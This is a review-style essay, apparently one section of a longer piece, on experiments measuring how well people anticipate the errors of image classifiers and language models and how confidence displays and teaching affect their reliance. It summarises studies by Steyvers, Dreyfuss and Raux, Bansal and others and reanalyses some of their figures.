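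In the second experiment, the researchers tested 78 people and varied how often the two faces belonged to different men, from half of the pairs to one in twenty. This had no significant effect on overall performance or on how participants handled wrong advice. When mismatches were rare, however, participants leaned more towards answering "same". That bias is reasonable when most pairs match, but it makes people more likely to miss an impostor. There is little evidence on missed impostors, because the block with the fewest mismatches had only two in its 40 pairs.

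The third experiment measured how certain 75 participants were of their answers, which they gave on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match". For half of the 160 pairs of faces, they also saw Facenet's similarity rating as a percentage. Performance was 29 points lower with wrong advice. Participants were also less certain when the advice was wrong, so they had some sense that these cases were doubtful, perhaps because the faces were harder to judge or because their own impression conflicted with the advice.

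Showing the similarity percentage raised performance by about one point overall and made participants more certain of their answers. When the advice was wrong, performance was slightly but not significantly lower with the percentage than without it. Certainty rose by about as much with wrong advice as with right advice. Most of the wrong predictions had percentages near the cut-off between "same" and "different", so a percentage in that range was a sign that the advice might be wrong, but only someone who knew the cut-off could recognise it.

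### Guidance that is right half the time

An experiment can separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the item by giving some people right advice and others wrong advice about the same item. Pearson, Dror and colleagues did this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026). Their 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were real photographs or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that the researchers had made up but attributed to an AI or to other people. The guidance was right for exactly half of the faces.

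| | Right guidance followed | Wrong guidance followed |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly from an AI | 30.5 of 40 (76%) | 17.9 of 40 (45%) |
| Supposedly from people | 30.2 of 40 (76%) | 16.7 of 40 (42%) |

The supposed source made no significant difference. Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it only when it was useful.

But people who ignore the guidance completely will also agree with right guidance more often than with wrong guidance, because they can often see the right answer for themselves. Someone who is right on 70% of the faces without help would agree with 70% of the right guidance and 30% of the wrong guidance. Suppose this person blindly follows the guidance on 21% of the faces and ignores it on the rest. They would then agree with

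0.21 + 0.79 × 0.70 = 76% of the right guidance and

0.21 + 0.79 × 0.30 = 45% of the wrong guidance.

These are the AI group's results. The calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that participants could have got them without any skill at telling good guidance from bad, beyond the ability to judge the faces, though it doesn't prove that they followed the guidance blindly.

Useless guidance may also have made people less accurate. Pearson and colleagues compare their participants' 66% accuracy with a baseline of 67% from an earlier study, and find no significant difference. But they also report that people in the earlier study averaged about 71% on the faces Pearson and colleagues selected, which is about five points higher than the participants who received guidance. Testing another group on the same faces without guidance would have shown whether the guidance lowered accuracy.

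In Pearson and colleagues' signal detection analysis, d' measures how much more readily people followed right guidance than wrong, and the bias measure c measures their general willingness to follow guidance. That follows from the definitions of a hit as a right answer when the guidance was right, and a false alarm as a wrong answer when the guidance was wrong. Pearson and colleagues instead describe d' as the ability to tell real faces from generated ones, and c as a tendency to answer "real". In the AI group d' was 0.87 and c was −0.32, so participants leaned towards following the guidance.

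Among people who received AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI had a lower d', meaning they were worse at telling right guidance from wrong. The study found no such effect in the group with human guidance, but it doesn't report a direct test of the difference between the groups.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the answers they were more confident in were right more often. The researchers used meta-d' to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If people's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers, meta-d' should be about as large as d'. In the AI group, meta-d' was only 0.13. Participants therefore had a little insight into which of their answers to trust, but much less than the researchers' description of "a good understanding of their capabilities" suggests.

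### Whether people weigh all mistakes alike

People can form very different impressions of two classifiers with the same accuracy. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people short sentences that online shoppers had supposedly written about either a laptop or a jacket. Each sentence had a label, "laptop" or "jacket", and participants said whether they agreed with it. The researchers didn't tell them who or what had chosen the labels.

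Three groups of 45 people saw the same 30 sentences with labels. Eight of the labels were wrong in each group (73% accuracy). In the first group, the mistakes were all on easy sentences, such as one about pockets and a hood. In the second, they were on difficult sentences, which 70% to 80% of people had classified correctly in an earlier test. In the third, they were on sentences that gave no real clue to the correct label, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Afterwards, participants estimated how many labels had been right.

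| Where the eight mistakes were | Labels accepted | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% | 73% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% | 73% |

The estimates differ mainly because people noticed different numbers of mistakes. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, participants accepted about 1% of the wrong labels on easy sentences, half on difficult ones and nearly two-thirds on impossible ones. There is no sign that they punished obvious mistakes especially harshly, since the group with easy mistakes rejected about 11 labels and estimated that about ten were wrong. The other groups estimated that more labels were wrong than they had rejected, so they apparently suspected some of the labels they had accepted.

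Seeing a label also influenced people's answers. In the earlier test, without labels, 20% to 30% of people chose the wrong product for a difficult sentence. When the wrong label was shown, about half accepted it. Several participants said they agreed with the label when in doubt. This happened without any mention of AI, so people may accept wrong outputs even if they have no particular faith in machines.

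The same uncertainty can also lead people to underestimate a perfect classifier's accuracy. Two further groups saw only correct labels, and the group whose sentences included difficult and impossible ones estimated lower accuracy than the group that saw only easy sentences.

When Papenmeier and colleagues asked why some labels were wrong, participants blamed difficulties they had faced themselves, such as vague wording or missing context. This resembles projection, but it fits badly with the group whose classifier failed on sentences that everyone found easy.

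The experiment doesn't compare false positives with false negatives, because half of the mistakes were on laptops and half on jackets, and neither counts as the positive answer. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a study by Kocielnik and others of a system that found meeting requests in emails and added them to a calendar. Users thought a version that avoided missing meetings was more accurate than one that avoided false entries. A missed meeting is probably more of a nuisance than an entry they can delete. People might judge the other way in an application where false alarms do more harm.

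### Trust ratings and acceptance rates

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system or how satisfied they are with its explanations, but the answers are a poor measure of how well people use it. In the forecasting experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 58% of participants trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates. In the decision experiment, 65% trusted it more when it listed ingredients, although participants caught fewer of its mistakes when it did.

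Kares and colleagues found a similar mismatch between trust and ability among graduates in information and communication technology. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures of one kind of object with their saliency maps. They then estimated how often the classifier would recognise such objects, and forecast whether it would be right about six new pictures. One group saw maps from GradCAM, another from Guided Backpropagation, which mostly traces edges, and the third from LIME, which marks out separate sections of the picture.

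| | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the accuracy estimate, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong forecasts about new pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier, from 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |

Participants who saw GradCAM maps gave significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong forecasts than the LIME group. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Before the test rounds, 96% of participants agreed they had a good understanding of how to use the maps, yet more than a third of their forecasts were wrong. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped. The error rate also combines forecasts of the classifier's correct and mistaken decisions,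 so it doesn't show whether GradCAM helped people foresee mistakes.

Mathematical tests of the maps gave yet another ranking, with Guided Backpropagation best on four of the seven measures. One of these, deletion, blacks out the highlighted pixels and records how far the classifier's score falls. Better deletion results went with better accuracy estimates for two of the three methods. On other measures, worse results went with better estimates. For example, estimates were better with GradCAM and LIME maps that changed more when the researchers slightly altered the picture, though such changes should make the maps less reliable.

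People's accounts of their own performance are also unreliable. In the HIVE studies, participants' ratings of their understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. On average, they would still choose a classifier without explanations over one with explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. In the experiment with real and generated faces, people who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

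Recording what people accept is better than asking them, but an acceptance rate alone can be just as misleading. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers. A perfect judge will accept the 75% of its recommendations that are right. Someone who accepts 75% of them at random will have the same acceptance rate, but only 62.5% of their final answers will be right.

The experiment on meals shows how this can mislead a designer. By the published figures, people accepted about 74% of the recommendations that came with ingredient lists and 68% of those that came with similar plates, so a designer who wanted people to trust the AI would choose the lists. But compared with the similar plates, the lists raised acceptance of right recommendations by only 3 percentage points, from 78% to 81%, and of wrong ones by 15 points, from 37% to 52%.

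## Expecting right and wrong answers from language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers to almost any question. Their mistakes don't divide neatly into false positives and false negatives. A model that names the wrong capital of Australia, for example, hasn't reported something absent or missed something present. Researchers therefore usually ask people how likely the model is to be right. Each estimate gives both a forecast and a confidence rating, so someone who says 20% expects a wrong answer and is 80% sure of it. Researchers can then calculate calibration, which most of the image experiments didn't allow.

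Lay users can see whether a picture shows a cat, but they often don't know the answer to a question they ask a language model. Without an answer of their own, they can't assume the model will give the same one, but they can still assume it will have trouble with questions they find hard. The model's wording also matters, because a classifier gives only a label, while a language model can explain a wrong answer in fluent sentences that sound certain.

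### Confidence in answers that come with an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that each of a language model's answers was right. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), used three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant judged a model's answers to 40 questions. In the first round of experiments, with 122 of the participants, the models explained their answers in their usual style.

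The researchers compared these estimates with the model's score, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer. Participants never saw this score. What the researchers call the calibration gap is the difference in calibration between people's confidence and the model's score, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone who is guessing.

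| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error, in points** | | | |
| Model's score | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People, usual explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, wording matched to the score | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Right answer rated above wrong one** | | | |
| Model's score | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| People, usual explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| People, wording matched to the score | 69% | 65% | 69% |

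With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than guessing (50%) at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The equivalent score for the cat and horse detector was about 63%, even though those participants forecast its decisions without seeing them. Steyvers and colleagues don't report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, but language-model scores this close to 50% mean that the two sets of confidence ratings overlapped heavily.

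On the multiple-choice questions, people's poor calibration came mainly from overconfidence, but on the trivia questions the calibration gap was only 2.4 points. The researchers picked questions that covered the range of the model's scores fairly evenly, so GPT-4o was right on only 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. Selecting questions this way can make people look more overconfident than they would on the full set, as it can in general-knowledge tests. The selection made much less difference for PaLM2, which was right on 50% of the selected questions and 51% of the full set, so the evidence that people overestimated that model is stronger.

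Participants had little knowledge of their own to check the model's answers against. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time it was the same. When the two answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

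### Longer and more certain explanations

In a second round, with the other 179 participants, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one 24 to 34. Some responses gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words.

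People were more confident when the wording was more certain or the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To test whether better wording could narrow the gaps, the researchers kept only the ratings whose wording happened to suit the model's score. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" for scores up to 0.65 and "sure" for scores above 0.75. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, and for GPT-4o, people's calibration error was lower than the model's.

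This was a simulation, because no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its scores. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 20.3 points and 65%, still better than with the usual explanations. The instruction to sound unsure could also change an explanation's content. In one example, GPT-3.5 answered a question about colliding carts correctly, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different option as correct.

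Matching the wording to the score didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. They were better at recognising doubtful answers but didn't know the right ones. Outside an experiment, that doubt would still be useful if it prompted someone to look the answer up.

The method can work only as well as the model's own estimate of whether it is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated how likely it was to succeed. Most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, except among Anthropic's Claude models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' total confidence across the four options of a multiple-choice question, which should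 be 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

Developers could correct for overconfidence by having the model write "sure" only when its score is very high. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because no cut-off can separate right and wrong answers that have the same score.

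### Expecting hard questions to be hard for the machine

When people forecast whether a language model will answer a question correctly, before seeing its answer, they seem to rely heavily on how hard the question is for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the percentage who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, and its accuracy hardly depended on how hard they were for people.

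The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant tried to solve ten problems, and 911 of them estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person.

People's estimates of ChatGPT's accuracy averaged 80%, which was almost exactly right. But the estimates ranged from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, making them too high on easy problems and too low on hard ones. They fell by 3.2 points for each ten-point increase in the problems' difficulty for humans, while ChatGPT's actual accuracy fell by about one point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

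The accurate average also hides other errors. In 43% of cases, participants said that ChatGPT was certain to be right. Since the overall average was 80%, their remaining estimates must have averaged about 65%. If ChatGPT was right 82% of the time in both sets of cases, the estimates were 18 points too high when participants were certain and 17 points too low otherwise. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The true errors were probably somewhat smaller, because Dreyfuss and Raux found that participants' estimates were somewhat related to ChatGPT's results, though much less than estimates about people were to people's results.

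Dreyfuss and Raux describe projection with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI.

If λ is 1, people assume a problem is exactly as hard for the machine as for humans, and if λ is 0, they judge its difficulty for the machine correctly. In the image experiments, people could project their own answer onto the classifier, whereas here they project how hard the question is, which they can do without knowing the answer.

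Estimates for a random person fell by 6.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. Among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of other people's abilities, estimates for a random person fell by only 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics, rather than projecting only part of the difficulty onto it.

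People mistakenly expected this model to do worse on the harder problems in this set, though that was a reasonable expectation for anyone who had never seen its results. The accuracy figures are now out of date. If a newer model got nearly every school problem right, the same estimates would be too low at every level of difficulty, especially the hardest.

### Generalising from one answer to another

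People who think of a machine as having a general level of ability should learn more from some answers than from others. Suppose a strong student gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. If a student is equally likely to be either, one wrong answer on an easy problem lowers the chance that this is the strong student from 50% to 20%. A wrong answer on a hard problem lowers it only to 33%. A right answer raises it to 75% if the problem was hard, but only to 54% if it was easy. (These numbers are invented.)

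In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants estimated ChatGPT's chances on a hard problem, then learned how it had done on a different one and could revise their estimate. The published regressions imply that a success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. This reasoning works for students, but it was misleading for ChatGPT, which failed about as often on easy problems as on hard ones.

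In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences across 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. They collected 18,972 examples in which someone estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

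The researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict when people would change their expectations of a model after seeing it answer a question. It predicted that people were more likely to do so after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). The type of question also mattered. For example, seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly would do little to change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the basic question wrong would be more likely to change them.

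Vafa and colleagues argue that such inferences can make a more capable model worse in practice. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits uses it only for arithmetic and always gets right answers. The same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, trusts it with all three subjects, and gets wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

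To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them on how well their answers matched people's expectations. For each question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is a person's belief that it would be right, and α is how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. The researchers then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes are costly.

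The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The best score at the 99% threshold was 0.392, for a small model called Alpaca. At this threshold, the formula puts almost all of the weight on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. The average belief that the model would get those questions right was therefore about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. This one-point difference could easily be chance, since it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and depends mostly on the wrong answers. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates, and BERT was trained on answers from people who were not judging GPT-4 or Alpaca in particular.

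A firmer result is that, for all eight models, people's estimated belief that the model would answer correctly was above 60% on the questions it got wrong. Similarly, people usually expected image classifiers to be correct when they were about to make a mistake.

### From expectations to use

People can keep wrong expectations even after a lot of practice. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign each of 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI, and told them after each problem whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours, one for easy and one for hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to assign easy problems to a person and hard ones to the AI.

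Some participants saw an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and was described as an active agent. Of these, 55% ended up with the best policy and 34% gave the AI all the problems. Among participants who saw it presented as a neutral "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a human-like presentation increases projection. The presentation may also have made people trust the AI more in general, which would be another reason to give it all the problems.

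They also tested reactions to Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real answers that other parents had rated as useless. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Participants who saw the strange mistakes were less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot than those who saw the reasonable ones (39% against 49%). Fewer also used it (1.3% against 3.3%), but that is only about six people against 15.

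Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected a similar result in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but didn't find it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers arranged for one, three or five attempts to fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw failures on complex ones (25 cents).

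Participants bid less when they had seen more failures, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they bid exactly what the chance was worth to them, they expected success 54%, 48% and 42% of the time, while the tool had just succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of its attempts. They may have bid low because they disliked risk or doubted their ability to write the instructions. Even so, their implied expectations fell by only 12 percentage points while the tool's success rate fell by 40, which suggests that they learned less from the demonstrations than they could have.

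### Forecasting newer models

Participants in the diagram experiment also forecast whether each of the ten attempts would succeed, but Anthis and colleagues don't report how accurate those forecasts were. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked lay users to forecast a current model's answers, recorded their confidence, and reported their accuracy separately for the answers the model got right and wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the pattern found with image classifiers holds for today's language models.

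The closest evidence is about models that have since been replaced. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in decision problems with no right or wrong answer. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

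How hard people find a question can predict a model's accuracy better than it did in the mathematics experiment. *SciPredict* (2026) tested language models on predicting the results of scientific experiments, and the models did better on questions that human experts had rated as easier. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares models' judgements with the consensus of human annotators in 100 cases. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the consensus in three of the 79 cases that annotators found clear (4%) and six of the 21 they were unsure about (29%). Some of those six may not be mistakes, because the consensus is less reliable when annotators are unsure.

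If all nine disagreements were mistakes by the model, someone who forecast a mistake whenever the annotators were unsure would predict six of them, a much larger share than participants predicted in the image experiments. They would also forecast mistakes for 15 of the model's 91 right answers, so 82% of their forecasts would be correct, compared with 91% if they always forecast a right answer.

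## Teaching people where a classifier fails

Feedback alone did little to help people foresee the baseball classifier's mistakes, so researchers have tried more direct help. They have studied which patterns of failure people can learn, taught people with chosen examples, described in words where a system tends to fail, and shown people the system's reported confidence. Any of these could help people predict more of a system's errors by showing them which outputs to doubt, or by making them doubt more outputs in general, including correct ones.

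### The cost of general scepticism

Suppose a cat detector makes 100 decisions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 70 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. After a general warning that the detector makes mistakes, the user also rejects a random fifth of the outputs they had accepted. If the user instead learns that the detector has trouble in the dark, they might reject six more outputs, all on dark pictures, of which four are wrong.

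| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Good judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| After a general warning | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| After learning about dark pictures | 68 | 14 | 82 |

The warning raises the user's accuracy on the classifier's errors from 50% to 60%, but lowers it on correct decisions from 87.5% to 70%. The user had been accepting 80 outputs, of which 70 were right, so an output rejected at random is seven times as likely to be right as wrong. The warning is worth giving only if accepting a wrong output does more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

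### Failures that follow a simple rule

People can learn a machine's failures by trial and error if the failures are simple and consistent enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game on Mechanical Turk. Workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

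The researchers randomly decided which objects counted as defective, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed. Workers also had no answer of their own that they might expect Marvin to share.

In the simplest conditions, Marvin failed on one group of objects defined by two features, such as red squares. Workers scored lower when it failed on two such groups, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when workers could see more features of each object, which gave them more rules to consider.

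People can be slow to learn even a simple rule about where a classifier fails, as one worker's record shows. The classifier, Marvin, failed on all small circles. The worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to distrust it on those too, and later made a mistake on a red one again. Most of the worker's bad decisions came before round 45.

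Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistent the failures were. The table shows the four conditions and the average return from accepting Marvin's advice in each, calculated from the payments.

| Chance of a mistake in the failure group | Chance of a mistake elsewhere | Return from accepting in the failure group | Return from accepting elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
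| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

The share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% during the game when Marvin made mistakes only in the failure group, but stayed close to 50% when it also made mistakes outside that group. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find such inconsistent failures hard to learn.

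The payments may be another reason. With mistakes both inside and outside the failure group, accepting advice outside it earned an average of 1 cent and carried a 15% risk of losing 16 cents. A cautious worker who had learned the rule perfectly might still have pressed "compute" every time. The researchers could have separated caution from ignorance by asking workers to state the rule.

Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. They probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn, which would make learning look easier than it was.

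Few image classifiers make mistakes in as simple a pattern as Marvin. The program that always answered "no" to "Is it raining?" came close, and people learned to forecast its failures. The baseball classifier's mistakes followed no such obvious pattern. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers choosing between two models should consider how predictable each model's mistakes are, and sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if users can learn its failures more easily.

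### Teaching with chosen examples

A teacher can speed up this learning by choosing the examples. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) assume that people who meet a new case apply the lesson of the most similar example they were taught, provided it is similar enough. Their algorithm then picks a small set of examples whose lessons cover as many future cases as possible. For a cat detector, one picture of a black cat in the shade might represent most of the cats it misses in poor light. People work through the examples with the AI's help and try to write their own guidelines for when to rely on it.

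Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on crowd workers answering questions that required combining several facts, and reported that the workers performed better when they drew the right lessons.

That comparison can't show how much the teaching helped, because workers who drew the right lessons may have been more careful or more able to begin with. A fair test has to compare everyone who received the teaching, including those who learned the wrong lesson, with everyone who didn't. A wrong lesson may also do harm if it leads people to reject good advice in some cases and accept bad advice in others.

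People who learn from examples have to find the pattern themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) presents an algorithm that finds groups of cases where either the person or the AI does badly, then describes each group in words. In one test, the researchers simulated a person and an AI with known weaknesses, such as city streets for the person and highway scenes for the AI, and checked whether the algorithm found these groups. In another, they gave it captions for pictures containing an apple and checked whether it produced the word "apple". These tests measure whether the descriptions are accurate, but people must also be able to act on them.

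### Describing weak spots in words

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or name birds. Each person judged 30 items. A simulated AI made one mistake on the 20 ordinary items and seven on the ten items from two groups it handled poorly. In the review task, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

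For each task, one group of participants worked without the AI, a second saw its answers, and a third saw its answers plus a note on every item of a type on which the AI performed poorly. A note might state that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of item, or that it confused two species 80% of the time.

Across the three tasks, the notes significantly improved accuracy on only one of the six weak groups, which contained two species of woodpecker. Participants who saw the AI's answers without notes did worse on these birds than those who had no AI. The notes undid that harm, probably because they made the correction obvious. If the AI usually confuses the two species, the better choice is the one it didn't name.

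In the review task, the notes made no significant difference on either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to overrule the AI. Yet reviews could only be genuine or fake, so anyone told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Participants who did this for both weak groups and accepted the AI's other answers would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. Accepting every answer would have got 22 right, and even the participants with notes averaged less than that. They may have trusted their own reading of the review more than the note, or not realised that they could make use of a usually wrong AI by reversing its answers.

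Participants with notes were significantly more accurate overall than those without the AI on two of the three tasks, but not significantly more accurate than those who saw the AI's answers without notes. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The notes didn't make people sceptical of the AI in general. On the ordinary items, participants with notes relied on it slightly more than those without, though this difference was also not significant. They may have taken a missing note as a sign that the answer was safe to accept. Ratings of trust in the AI didn't change. The researchers didn't ask participants how confident they were in their own answers.

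The note in this experiment appeared on the item itself, so participants didn't have to remember or recognise the weak groups, as people who learn about them in advance must. The researchers also used each bird's true species to decide whether it got a note, and a working system wouldn't have that information.

### Showing the machine's stated confidence

A classifier can show its confidence with each answer, so people don't have to learn a pattern in its mistakes. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested this with 201 online participants, who named the plants and animals in 32 photographs. They chose from six labels, then saw how the classifier ranked those labels and could change their answer. The top-ranked label was correct for 19 of the photographs (59%).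 About half of the participants also saw the classifier's probability for each label.

| | Ranking only | Ranking and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 52% | 57% |
| Average confidence | 56% | 58% |
| Overconfidence, as published | 5 points | 1 point |

Seeing the probabilities significantly improved participants' accuracy without significantly changing their confidence, so those who saw them were less overconfident. Overconfidence was low in both groups, but this is less certain because participants reported their confidence in bands, such as 80% to 99%, and the researchers counted each band at its lowest value. Using the midpoints would raise both groups' overconfidence by up to ten points, though the gap between the groups might change little.

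Participants who saw the probabilities were still slightly less accurate than they would have been by always choosing the classifier's first label. The averages combine cases where that label was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether participants caught more of the classifier's mistakes or just accepted more of its correct answers.

*Why not both?* (2025, *Frontiers in Computer Science*) compared four levels of information about a model's predictions. The 112 people in its analysis (120 in the abstract) judged from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. After answering, one group saw the model's prediction. A second group also saw the model's stated confidence. A third saw both, plus the model's recall for each income class, which is the share of people in that class it identified correctly. The fourth saw all of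 this and an explanation of which facts had mattered. The model was right on 75% of the cases.

Only the first two groups improved significantly on their own unaided answers. The other two started out more accurate, so they had less room to improve. Most of the benefit came when participants were unsure and the model was confident.

In a final test, none of the additional information significantly improved people's ability to spot the model's wrong predictions. Explanations did help people forecast the model's predictions, which is another sign that the two skills are different. The test had only two questions on each skill, so it could have missed small improvements.

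The recall figures changed which predictions people followed. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw recall switched to the model's answer 89% of the time if it predicted a lower income and 41% of the time if it predicted a higher one. Those who saw only the model's stated confidence switched 60% and 57% of the time, respectively. The researchers regard this as a benefit of combining recall with stated confidence.

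Recall may have misled participants, though, because it starts from people's true income and a user has to start from the model's prediction. Suppose the model correctly identifies 91% of lower earners and 59% of higher earners, and there are 100 people in each class. (The 91% is from the study, and the 59% is chosen to give an overall accuracy of 75%.)

| The model's prediction | Number of predictions | Number right | Share right |
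|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 132 | 91 | 69% |
| Higher income | 68 | 59 | 87% |

In this example, the predictions of a higher income deserve more trust, even though the model's recall for higher earners is worse. Predictions of a lower income would deserve more trust if higher earners were rare, but they made up half of the cases in the experiment. Participants who saw recall may therefore have become sceptical of the more trustworthy predictions. When they changed their answers, they ended up right 58% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw only the stated confidence. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance.

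### When the stated confidence is misleading

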